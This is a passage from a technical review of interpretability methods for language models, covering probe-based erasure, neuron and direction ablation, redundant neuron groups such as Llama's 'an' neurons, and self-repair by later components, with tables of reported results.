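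After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 cases. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer on brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on parity. A probe for K labels can use up to K − 1 directions, and refitted probes still recovered their accuracy when Jiang deleted all of these directions together.

Deleting one direction reduced the models' own accuracy on brackets by close to a third, although the refitted probe lost nothing. On parity and permutations, the models lost at most 4.9%. The deletion removed neither bracket depth nor parity, so this difference doesn't show that the models need bracket depth and can do without parity. The difference may also be smaller than these figures suggest, because the losses on parity in a separate control experiment were 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer.

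### Deleting directions until no linear probe works

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the usual way to finish the job, called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete every direction the classifier uses. This projects the activations onto its nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weighted sums are all zero.
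3. Train a new classifier on what remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The deleted directions together form a subspace, so this method is a form of subspace erasure. It includes the refit check, because every round trains a new classifier.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection on gender in GloVe embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. After 35 rounds of projection, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network trained on the same projected vectors still reached 85.0%. This kind of erasure prevents linear probes from recovering a property, but nonlinear probes may still recover it.

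The number of rounds doesn't measure how many copies of the information there are. In the layer of 100 noisy copies, removing the information takes one round if the deleted direction is exactly right and more if it is slightly off. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) instead deletes a single direction based on the average vector for each label. This made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to recover as the 35 rounds had, and it changed the rest of the space less. When the iterative method needs hundreds of directions, this may be partly because of how it chooses them.

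### Part of speech in BERT's word predictions

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method of erasing a property and then observing the model's behaviour. They applied iterative nullspace projection to the vectors that feed BERT's word-prediction layer, and stopped when a new classifier for the property scored within one point of always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Deleting hundreds of directions damages the model regardless of what those directions encode, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

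| Property | Directions deleted, of 768 | Probe accuracy before (baseline) | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation, 41 labels | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase, yes or no | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

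Word accuracy was about 94% before any deletion. The 12-tag result is the most convincing, because erasing part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points and the random deletion lowered it by under five. For grammatical relations, the erasure left only 30 directions, and deleting 738 random ones was nearly as destructive, so that comparison is not very informative. Phrase starts were easy to decode, yet erasing them did not reduce accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer depend on them at this point.

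To check whether erasing a property had also removed other information, they added the correct label back as extra input and retrained the final step. Word accuracy rose to 97.3% for 12-tag part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information as well.

The 94% starting accuracy is high because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was masked, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.0%. Erasing the 12-tag part-of-speech information cut it to 33.3%, while deleting random directions cut it only to 54.6%. BERT's final step therefore does use something in the part-of-speech directions when it has to work out a word from its context.

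### Erasure in small and pretrained models

Jiang put the same method to work on the synthetic tasks, and reported the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance:

relative loss = (clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance)

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model is reduced to guessing. On parity and permutations, the small models' values were between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting random subspaces of the same size gave values of at most 0.04. The models depended heavily on directions that had looked almost irrelevant when Jiang deleted them one at a time.

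Brackets were harder to test because every run hit the limit of 100 deleted directions out of 128, and deleting that many at random caused a loss of between 0.31 and 0.64. Jiang therefore compared erasure with random deletion at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 0.83 from erasure and 0.04 from random deletion.

Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on these tasks. Both have 768 neurons in each layer's output, and the limit was 256 directions.

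| Model and task | Refitted probe, before → after | Chance | Relative loss, erasure | Relative loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 98.1% → 53.8% | 50% | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 98.0% → 63.5% | 50% | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 98.5% → 42.0% | 9% | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 98.7% → 49.2% | 9% | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.10 |

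With only one direction deleted, Mamba's loss on parity had been 0.02%, far below 0.89, partly because Jiang standardized the neurons before fitting the probe. Converting the weights back divides each one by its neuron's standard deviation, so neurons that barely vary end up with large weights. The resulting direction in Mamba carried no more variation than a random one, so deleting it changed almost nothing.

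Most of the erasures were incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance before the limit, and many of the small models fell short too. For the LSTM on parity, a refitted probe still reached 85.9% after 100 directions were deleted, yet the model had lost 97% of its accuracy above chance. Parity was still in the layer, but, as in the two-neuron example, the rest of the model couldn't use it in that form. Jiang reads the pretrained losses as lower bounds on how much accuracy complete erasure would remove. That is reasonable, but until the probe reaches chance, the losses show only that the models need the deleted directions.

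The random controls also have a weakness, because they match the erased subspace in size but not in how much the activations vary along it. For single directions, Jiang matched the variance too, and erasing those control directions lowered performance by at most 0.004.

One run raises doubts about the whole approach. In a small Mamba trained on parity, 23 deletions reduced a refitted probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the model still solved the task as well as before. Parity may have survived in a nonlinear form, although this was the last of four layers, so the model had little computation left to decode it. The probe may also have missed a faint linear signal that was enough for the output step. Jiang doesn't establish which explanation is right, and a single seed isn't enough to do so.

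It is also unclear how far these results carry over to grammar. Jiang trained or fine-tuned every model to track one exact quantity, whereas an ordinary language model keeps grammatical number in the same neurons as many other kinds of information.

The layer where a probe works best is a poor guide to where deletion does the most damage. On brackets, probe accuracy in Mamba-130M peaked in the last layer. Deleting the probe's direction reduced performance by 0.7% in that layer and by 46% four layers earlier.

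### Language identity after ten deletions

Refitted probes also recover in much larger models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters represent which of eleven languages a maths problem is written in. They averaged each model's activations for each language and found the ten directions along which those averages differ. They then deleted all ten directions and tested both a frozen probe and a refitted one.

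In three of the models, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 100% to between 24% and 36%. In the fourth, R1-Distill-7B, it fell only to 94.6%. Refitted probes scored at least 99.7% in every model, at every layer and for every number of deleted directions that Punglia and colleagues tried.

The controls make the frozen probe look even less informative. Deleting ten random directions left its accuracy at 100%, but deleting the ten directions of greatest overall variation, which Punglia and colleagues found without using language labels, cut it to between 19% and 36% in the same three models. The random control therefore doesn't show that the language directions were special. A frozen probe can fail because the activations have changed a lot, even if the change has little to do with the property.

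The choice of texts probably explains why so much information survived. Punglia and colleagues found the ten directions on competition problems but trained the probes on grade-school problems. Deleting all ten makes the languages' average activations identical on the competition problems, so a linear probe should not be able to tell the languages apart there. On the grade-school problems, the languages evidently also differ along other directions, so an erasure that works on one kind of text can fail on another.

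These tests changed activations one layer at a time without running the rest of the model, so they don't show whether the surviving information affects what the model writes.

### Neurons that detect machine-written text

In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026), the frozen probe gives the clear result. Blicharz and Grunwald studied whether a person or a machine wrote a text, which is not a linguistic label in the usual sense, but the method is the same. They recorded the output of BERT's 12 layers at the special token that represents the whole text, 9,216 neurons in total. For each of six text generators, they used 3,750 human-written and 3,750 machine-written texts.

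An L1 probe selected 53 to 92 neurons, depending on the generator and the sample. For each generator, 45 to 62 neurons appeared in at least 80% of the 15 runs. New probes trained on only these stable neurons, fewer than 1% of the 9,216, reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for probes trained on all of them.

Blicharz and Grunwald then replaced the selected neurons' activations with averages and tested the full probe without retraining it. For five of the six generators, accuracy fell by 0.03 to 0.11 points, within the variation between runs. Since the frozen probe kept its accuracy, the other neurons must also carry the information. An L2 probe would also be expected to give this result, because it splits its weight among neurons that are near-copies of each other, and a pool of all 12 layers may contain many.

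For the sixth generator, Cohere's Command model, accuracy fell by 1.06 points, compared with 0.06 when random neurons were ablated. Blicharz and Grunwald propose that its signal is partly localized in the selected neurons, although they call the same signal diffuse in an appendix. Their other measurements suggest a simpler explanation, that more of Cohere's texts lie near the boundary between the two labels, where a small change can flip the prediction. Cohere's texts are the hardest to tell from human ones, with a full-probe accuracy of 90.5%. In the stable neurons, their average activations are also closer to those of human text than any other generator's, and the L1 probe's weights are by far the largest.

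A swap experiment supports this reading. When Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the selected neurons' activations on human texts with those from machine-written texts, 8.2% of predictions flipped for Cohere and at most 3.1% for any other generator. Swapping random neurons also flipped more predictions for Cohere (0.79%, against at most 0.32% for the others). For Cohere, the selected neurons flipped about ten times as many predictions as random ones, and the ratio was similar for the other generators, so Cohere's predictions are more fragile in general.

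They didn't retrain a probe on only the unselected neurons. Such a probe might recover the missing point, in which case the selected neurons would be as redundant for Cohere as for the rest.

### The order of checks

The cheap checks come first, and the running model comes last:

1. Make sure that the probe and the ablation use the same vector. Mamba blocks return their own output and the running total separately, and the total alone is the vector from one block earlier. Standard software for Pythia normalizes the last layer's vector before returning it.
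2. Test the frozen probe on the ablated activations. If its accuracy holds, the property is still there.
3. If its accuracy falls, refit the probe on the ablated activations, with the same settings and new test sentences. If the refitted probe recovers, the ablation has not removed the property.
4. To test whether the model needs the property itself, keep deleting directions until a refitted linear probe is at the most-common-label baseline. Confirm this on a different kind of text, and try a nonlinear probe.
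5. Delete the same number of random neurons or directions, including some with similar variance. If that alone does serious damage, compare the two at a smaller number.
6. Run the model with the altered activations, at several layers and with several seeds where possible. Report the refitted probe's accuracy next to the model's loss, since the loss has a different meaning in each row below.

| Refitted probe | Model's performance | Conclusion |
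|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Falls more than with random deletions | The model uses the deleted neurons or directions, but it may not need the property |
| Recovers | Unchanged | The model can do without the deleted part, and may read the property elsewhere |
| At baseline | Falls more than with random deletions | The model needs the linearly readable information at that layer, or something deleted along with it |
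| At baseline | Unchanged | The model doesn't need the linearly readable form at that layer, though it may use a nonlinear one |

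## Ablating groups of neurons in a running model

Ablating neurons in a running model can show whether the model has backups for the neurons it uses. If several neurons can do the same job, ablating any one of them should barely change the model's predictions, but ablating all of them should change the predictions a lot. Testing this requires ablating neurons both individually and in groups, and the results depend on what replaces their activations.

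### Zero, the average or another sentence's value

Researchers replace a neuron's activation in three main ways. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a collection of texts. Resampled ablation sets it to the neuron's activation on another text, chosen at random.

An example with redundant neurons shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose three neurons each encode whether a noun is singular or plural, with an activation of 5 + y, where y is +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The next layer adds the three activations, subtracts 15 and treats a positive result as plural. In the intact model, the result is 3y, which always has the right sign.

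| Replacement | Accuracy with one neuron ablated | Accuracy with two ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 50% |
| Average (5) | 100% | 100% |
| Value from another sentence | 100% | 50% |

Zeroing one neuron leaves 2y − 5, which is negative for every noun, so the model always outputs "singular". The neuron looks indispensable even though two perfect copies remain. The error comes from removing the constant 5, which the next layer's calculation depends on, not from losing information about grammatical number. Arora and colleagues warn that zero ablation can produce activations unlike any the model normally has. This risk is smaller for a neuron that is close to zero on most words.

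Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only y, so one surviving neuron is enough. Resampling two neurons from the same sentence gives them the wrong number half the time, and together they then outweigh the third. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the model can do without the information in the ablated neurons, while resampling tests whether the other neurons can overcome wrong information. Resampling has the advantage of using only values the neuron really takes, which in this example are 4 and 6, whereas mean ablation uses their average, 5, which never occurs.

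The average also depends on the texts used to compute it. If they all follow one template, such as "The key near the cabinets", replacing the neurons' activations with their average removes only the information that varies between those texts, while using an average over general text removes more.

### Random groups of the same size

As with deleted directions, the drop in accuracy from ablating selected neurons needs to be compared with the drop from ablating the same number at random. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, using seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

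For each phenomenon, they used half the pairs to find the 1% of layer-output dimensions whose activation size best distinguished the two kinds of sentence. In GPT2-XL, that is 768 of 76,800 dimensions. They then set those dimensions to zero and tested the model on the other half of the pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for a random 1%. Mean ablation of the selected dimensions also did more damage than mean ablation of random ones, so the difference doesn't come only from using zero.

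The effect varied widely between models. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.72 in Mistral-7B, but by only 0.76 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which is less than the average drop from random ablation across the seven models. Other neurons in DeepSeek may carry the same information, or the selection may have missed the neurons that matter, and this experiment can't show which explanation is right.

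A model may not need a neuron that responds reliably to a phenomenon. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the neuron selection on separate halves of the sentences, the two lists shared between 63% and 95% of their neurons, depending on the phenomenon. But ablation did not impair the model significantly more on phenomena with more consistent lists. Redundancy would produce this result, because a neuron can respond consistently even if other neurons could take its place.

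The lists for different kinds of agreement also overlapped. Each of the three kinds studied (subject-verb, determiner-noun and pronoun agreement) shared 15% to 23% of its dimensions with the other two, and only 6% to 8% with phenomena that don't involve agreement. Among 57 languages, those with more similar syntax shared more dimensions for subject-verb agreement. Ablating dimensions chosen for one kind of agreement in English may therefore also affect other kinds and other languages.

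Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) show why the random control matters in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2 models on English and one of 15 other languages, and varied how late in training English was introduced. They selected the 5% of units inside each attention and MLP block that responded most reliably to grammatical English sentences, 3,223 units in all. Zeroing these units lowered accuracy on BLiMP by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units.

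When Issam and colleagues instead zeroed selected dimensions of the layers' outputs, accuracy also fell, but zeroing random dimensions lowered it by almost the same amount. Without this control, the selected dimensions would have seemed specialized for grammar. The result changed when a translation in the model's other language preceded the English sentence. Zeroing the selected dimensions then lowered accuracy by nearly 5%. Issam and colleagues attribute this drop to the selected dimensions being in later layers, with few layers after them to compensate.

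The translation also changed which units the method selected. Zeroing units selected both with and without the translation did more than twice as much damage as zeroing the same number of units selected only with it. The units that matter most for English grammar therefore seem to be the ones the model uses in both situations. Models trained on more similar first languages also shared more selected units, but the relationship was modest, with a correlation no stronger than −0.37 between syntactic distance and the number of shared units.

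A random control group needs to match the ablated group in size, but that is only the minimum. Most MLP units do little on any particular sentence, so ablating a few at random will usually have no effect, and almost any group of active units will look important by comparison. A stricter control also matches the layers of the ablated neurons and how strongly they usually affect the output.

### Finding neurons that work together

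Selecting neurons for a known grammatical phenomenon assumes that the model's internal divisions match linguists' categories. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, avoided this assumption by first looking for neurons that affect the same predictions, then investigating what those neurons do. They studied the MLP units of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 units each.

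They began by estimating how much each neuron affected the model's prediction on 10 million prompts. If h is the neuron's activation at the last token and ŷ is the word that the model considers most likely, the score is

a = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ)/∂h|

The derivative measures how fast the log probability changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation, h, estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero without having to do so. As a check, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in one layer included between 61% and 93% of the neurons that *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) had linked to four kinds of arithmetic question.

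The search for groups then took three steps:

1. For each prompt, keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
2. Connect two neurons if they appear together on far more prompts than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting network into groups of closely connected neurons. Repeat this at six levels of detail, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.

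Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which were among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. They then tested each group on new prompts and set thresholds for how much the model's predictions changed.

To measure the change, they used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(w) is the intact model's probability for next word w and q(w) is the probability after ablation,

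KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]

summed over all words. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. For a sense of scale, suppose the intact model is certain of the next word and the logarithms are natural. A KL of 0.2 then means that the word's probability has dropped to 82%, and a KL of 0.7 means that it has dropped to about 50%.

Each test zeroes MLP units in a chosen set of layers at the last token only. A group passes on a prompt if it meets all three thresholds in the same set of layers.

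| Test | MLP units zeroed in the chosen layers | Threshold | Median KL for the "an" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on units | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on units | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |

The layer test rules out trivial results. If a set of layers contributes nothing to a prediction, ablating every neuron in them does no harm, so any group of neurons in those layers would count as sufficient.

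### Six neurons that follow "an"

The last column of the table describes a group of six neurons that make the model choose words starting with a vowel after "an". There is one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The six come from a larger group that passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an".

Those prompts include only successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model relies on the group after "an". So Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the group had succeeded on them. The medians in the table come from this sample. Removing the six neurons changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, a large effect given that this probability averaged 0.57. On the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the preferred word changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random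 neurons had almost no effect on most prompts.

The six layers contain 86,016 MLP units. Zeroing all of them except the six neurons and four always-on ones changed the preferred word's probability by only 0.08 on average.

In the necessity test, everything outside the group kept running, including all the attention heads and the other 26 layers. On most of these prompts, none of it made up for the loss of the six neurons, so the model has no adequate backup for them there. The exceptions include set phrases such as "to give you an example", where the earlier words determine the next one.

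Removing only the six neurons had a larger median effect than removing nearly all the MLP units in their layers (4.99 against 3.15). Some of the other units therefore seem to make the prediction worse when the six are missing. They may raise the probability of words that fit the meaning of the sentence but start with a consonant.

The sufficiency result shows that ten neurons can replace the MLP blocks of six layers at one position. The rest of the model still supplies the context and most of the meaning, so the result doesn't show that these neurons can choose the next word alone.

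### Removing the six in every combination

The group as a whole is necessary, but its members might still be able to replace one another. To test this, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group had passed and tried all 64 combinations of keeping and removing the six neurons. They kept the other MLP units in the six layers at zero, except for the always-on ones.

With all six neurons in place, the mean KL divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it at 0.06 to 0.07. Removing the neurons in layers 14 and 5 together raised it to 0.65, and also removing the one in layer 12 raised it to 2.20. Removing all six raised it to 4.56.

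Keeping only the layer-14 neuron lowers the KL from 4.56 to 0.68. Keeping the layer-5 neuron as well lowers it to 0.07, nearly as low as with all six neurons. Ablating one neuron at a time would have made the six look equally unimportant. The layer-14 neuron is still replaceable, since keeping the neurons in layers 5 and 12 without it lowers the KL to about 0.2.

Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace each other. To see how voting can produce such results, suppose that the log odds of a vowel-initial word are −4 with none of the six neurons, and that each neuron adds 2. With all six, the log odds are 8, a probability of 99.97%. Removing one neuron lowers them to 6, or 99.75%, which hardly affects the prediction.

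| Neurons removed | KL, six equal votes (calculated) | Mean KL, "an" group | Removed from the "an" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | None |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.06–0.07 | Any one |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.65 | Layers 14 and 5 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 2.20 | Layers 14, 5 and 12 |
| 6 | 4.01 | 4.56 | All six |

Every neuron in the calculation contributes equally, but the damage from removing one depends on how many have already been removed. The damage is 0.001 for the first neuron removed and 0.11 for the third. In the real group, the damage becomes large after fewer removals, as one would expect if its neurons contribute unequally and the largest contributors are removed first.

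The effect of a pair can be compared with the effects of its members by calculating

interaction = KL(both removed) − KL(first removed) − KL(second removed) + KL(neither removed)

For the neurons in layers 14 and 5, this gives between 0.57 and 0.59, almost all of the pair's effect. A positive interaction means either neuron can largely compensate for the loss of the other, not that they carry identical signals. In the calculated example, every pair has a positive interaction simply because the six votes add up to more than the model needs.

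Testing every combination is possible only for small groups. A group of 20 neurons has over a million combinations, and a group of 200 has 19,900 pairs alone. For larger groups, researchers can remove neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal does the most further damage. Ranking the neurons by single ablations would be useless here because the six single-ablation scores are almost the same.

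Another group in Llama lacks this tolerance. Its seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In one prompt, the model uses them to repeat the file name "Delta" from "Delta.exe". Removing one layer-23 neuron from this group raises the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. Arora and colleagues found a similar case in the version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned for conversation. Scaling one neuron's activation changed the model's top answer from a state's capital to the state itself on most of their questions.

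The "an" group and the copying group pass the same three tests, so passing doesn't show whether a group's neurons are redundant. A count of necessary neurons should therefore state whether the researcher removed them one at a time or all together. The "an" group has six necessary neurons if they are removed together, but none if they are removed one at a time.

### How many predictions depend on small groups

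Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups of neurons, including several for grammatical number. Nine neurons in the first seven layers detect the plural ending "-s", and without them the model continues as if the noun were singular. Another nine determine whether the model writes "is" or "are" after "there". When the researchers removed these, the model completed "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "is" instead of "are".

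At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of new prompts. This standard is easy to meet, because a group counts even if it accounts for only one layer's contribution. The share falls to 8.7% if the same group must account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% if it must account for at least twelve. Groups of 16 or fewer neurons cover 6.7% of prompts in at least one layer.

Some of these successes could be due to chance, since many groups and sets of layers could pass on each prompt. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and layers and the number of groups each neuron appeared in. This is a much stricter control than six random neurons, because the shuffled groups consist of neurons that do affect predictions. In a smaller search based on one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts,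 compared with 9.94% for the real groups.

The real groups clearly do better than chance, but passing on one prompt is weak evidence that a group has a particular function. Passing on thousands of prompts of the same kind, as with "an", is much stronger evidence.

The 10.3% doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour is redundant. Suppose two separate groups of neurons can each produce the right verb. Removing either one leaves the prediction intact, so both fail the necessity test. The method can detect them only if it happens to put them in a single group. It is therefore more likely to detect functions whose redundant neurons are all in one group than functions with a complete backup in another group.

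The scoring formula may also miss redundant neurons. In the calculation with six equal votes, the model already assigns a probability close to 1 to the next word starting with a vowel, so a small change in any one vote hardly affects it. The formula therefore gives each neuron a score of about 0.0007, although removing all six has an effect of 4.01. Keeping the top five neurons in each layer, whatever their scores, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

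The other 90% of prompts may depend on larger groups or groups the search didn't find. Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last token, so they would also miss a mechanism in which some neurons mark the subject as plural and others, several words later, determine the verb.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

In the experiment that gave their count of about 200 for Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues ablated neurons at every position. For each of the four sentence types, they used 300 pairs for choosing neurons and 40 for testing. One type puts a phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Their measure, m, is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

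They calculated m in four conditions. M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every MLP unit at its average. C keeps only the chosen group and sets all the other MLP units to their averages, while C̄ sets only the chosen group to its averages. Two ratios then describe the group:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where each m is an average over the test sentences. Faithfulness is the share of the MLP units' contribution that the group preserves alone. The name "completeness" is confusing, because the ideal value is 0. It is the share of the contribution that remains after the group is gone.

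In the example below, m is 4 in the intact model and 1 with all MLP units ablated.

| Situation | m with only the group kept | m with only the group ablated | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup outside the group | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial backup | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full backup | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence split evenly between the group and the rest | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

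Faithfulness is the same in the first three rows, so it can't show whether other MLP units could replace the group. Completeness can, because it measures what remains without the group, much as a refitted probe measures what is left in a layer. If other units could replace the group, m would stay high without it.

The group of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on completeness as well as faithfulness. This is good evidence that few other MLP units can replace the group as a whole. The evidence doesn't extend to attention heads, which keep running in all four conditions. If they can produce agreement without the MLP units, m(∅) is high, and both formulas subtract it.

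The group may still contain redundant neurons. Arora and colleagues chose the neurons with the highest estimated individual effects, which doesn't exclude near-copies. Perhaps 50 of the 200 would work as well, but they didn't test this by ablating subsets of the group.

The "an" group is far smaller, but the two studies also removed very different amounts of the model.

| | "An" followed by a vowel | Subject-verb agreement |
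|---|---|---|
| Neurons kept | 6, plus 4 always-on | About 200, counted separately at each position |
| Neurons ablated | Other MLP units in six layers, at the last token | All other MLP units, at every position |
| Replacement | Zero | Average |
| Components left running | Attention heads, other MLP blocks, all earlier positions | Attention heads |
| Output measured | Probabilities of all next words | Preference between two verb forms |

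Arora and colleagues' test is harder in that it leaves so little of the model intact. It is easier in that mean ablation keeps each neuron's average contribution and the measure ignores every word except two verb forms. Comparing 6 with 200 therefore can't show that agreement needs more neurons than choosing a word after "an".

### Dispensable units and an important direction

If many neurons carry the same signal, removing that signal from all of them at once should do far more damage than removing one neuron. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) tested this in a specially built model with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. A quarter of each MLP block's capacity goes to units that combine two conditions, such as "A and B" or "A but not B". This design makes some units easier to interpret than those in an ordinary transformer.

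One unit in the first layer separates function words such as "the" from content words such as names. Ablating it changed the model's prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats. Oskin then deleted the direction for this distinction from the whole layer's output, which did 148 times as much damage as deleting a random direction of the same length. For a unit that detects sentence boundaries, deleting the corresponding direction did 228 times as much damage as deleting a random one.

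The contrast supports Oskin's conclusion that single-unit ablations can badly understate how much a model uses a property. But the ratios don't measure the absolute size of the damage, because deleting one random direction may do almost no damage. A random direction may also carry much less variation than the direction it is compared with, a weakness shared by Jiang's random controls. The damage was concentrated at the relevant words, though only moderately for function words, where it was 1.6 times as high as elsewhere.

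It is also unclear where the redundant copies are. A word's identity shows whether it is a function word, so the embeddings may give the first layer this information directly. The model could then do without the unit even if no other MLP unit duplicates it.

Oskin found a similar pattern across layers. Ablating the special units in one layer at a time raised the loss by amounts that added up to about 3.5 nats, while ablating them in all layers at once raised it by 5.16 nats. The difference suggests that some layers can compensate when the special units in others are removed. However, ablating the same number of random ordinary units in every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the damage may come from removing so much of the network.

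Oskin's second model has more clearly grammatical units, which respond to words such as "more" or "neither" and help predict "than" or "nor" a word or two later. Oskin didn't ablate those units one at a time or delete their directions, so the evidence for redundancy applies only to the simpler distinctions in the first layer.

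## Separating spare copies from compensation by later components

Ablating a neuron can look harmless because other neurons already carried the same information, and later layers still read it from them. It can also look harmless because later components change their own outputs in response, which partly restores the model's output. Researchers call this self-repair. Only the first process shows that the intact model holds spare copies.

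Self-repair can't occur within a single MLP block, because all the units compute their activations from the same input and ablating one doesn't change the others' activations. If the property can still be decoded from the block's other units with a refitted probe, they must have encoded it before the ablation. Probing a later layer or measuring the model's final output can't distinguish spare copies from self-repair.

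### Before, after and held fixed

The test starts from each component's direct contribution to the output. The model scores each possible next word by comparing a vector for that word with the token's final vector, the running total of what all the components have added. For the choice between "are" and "is", the direct contribution of component c is roughly

d = o · (u_are − u_is) / s

where o is the vector that c adds, u_are and u_is are the two word vectors, and s is the scale by which the last normalization step divides the total. These contributions add up to the margin, the score of "are" minus the score of "is". The test then has three steps:

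1. Run the intact model and record the output and direct contribution of every later component.
2. Ablate the chosen neurons, run the model again, and look for later components whose contributions have moved towards the right answer.
3. Repeat the ablation while holding those components at the outputs recorded in step 1. If the margin falls further, their response had been repairing the output.

Three toy models, each with a margin of 3 before ablation, show what the test can find. In the spare-copy model, two early neurons mark the subject as plural, and a later component adds +3 to the margin if either is active. In the backup model, the neuron to be ablated contributes +2, and a later component contributes +1, or +3 when the neuron is ablated. In the counterweight model, the neuron contributes +3, a later component contributes −2 in response, and the rest of the model adds +2.

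| Model | Later component, before → after | Margin, before → after | Margin with the later component held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copy | +3 → +3 | 3 → 3 | 3 |
| Backup | +1 → +3 | 3 → 3 | 1 |
| Counterweight | −2 → 0 | 3 → 2 | 0 |

The counterweight never supports the right answer, but when it stops opposing that answer, a neuron that contributes 3 appears to contribute 1.

It matters which later components are held at their original outputs, because some of them pass on the ablated neuron's signal. The contributions of these components fall after the ablation, so holding one at its original output restores the signal and hides real damage.

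### The Hydra effect and layer normalization

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. It also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the model's top-ranked word. If an ablation weakens that word, these layers may lower its score by less, which would offset some of the loss. Both effects appeared in models trained without dropout, so they don't depend on training a model to work with missing parts.

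*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traced part of self-repair to layer normalization and part to a small number of MLP neurons. Normalization divides the running total by a measure of its size. Suppose the margin is 6, one head contributes 1 of that, and ablating the head shrinks the divisor by a tenth. The remaining 5 becomes 5/0.9, or 5.56. The margin falls by 0.44 instead of 1, although no other component has changed its output.

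Like the toy counterweight, the neurons erase part of what an earlier head wrote, and they stop when that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes this conclusion.

### Backup heads for a missing name

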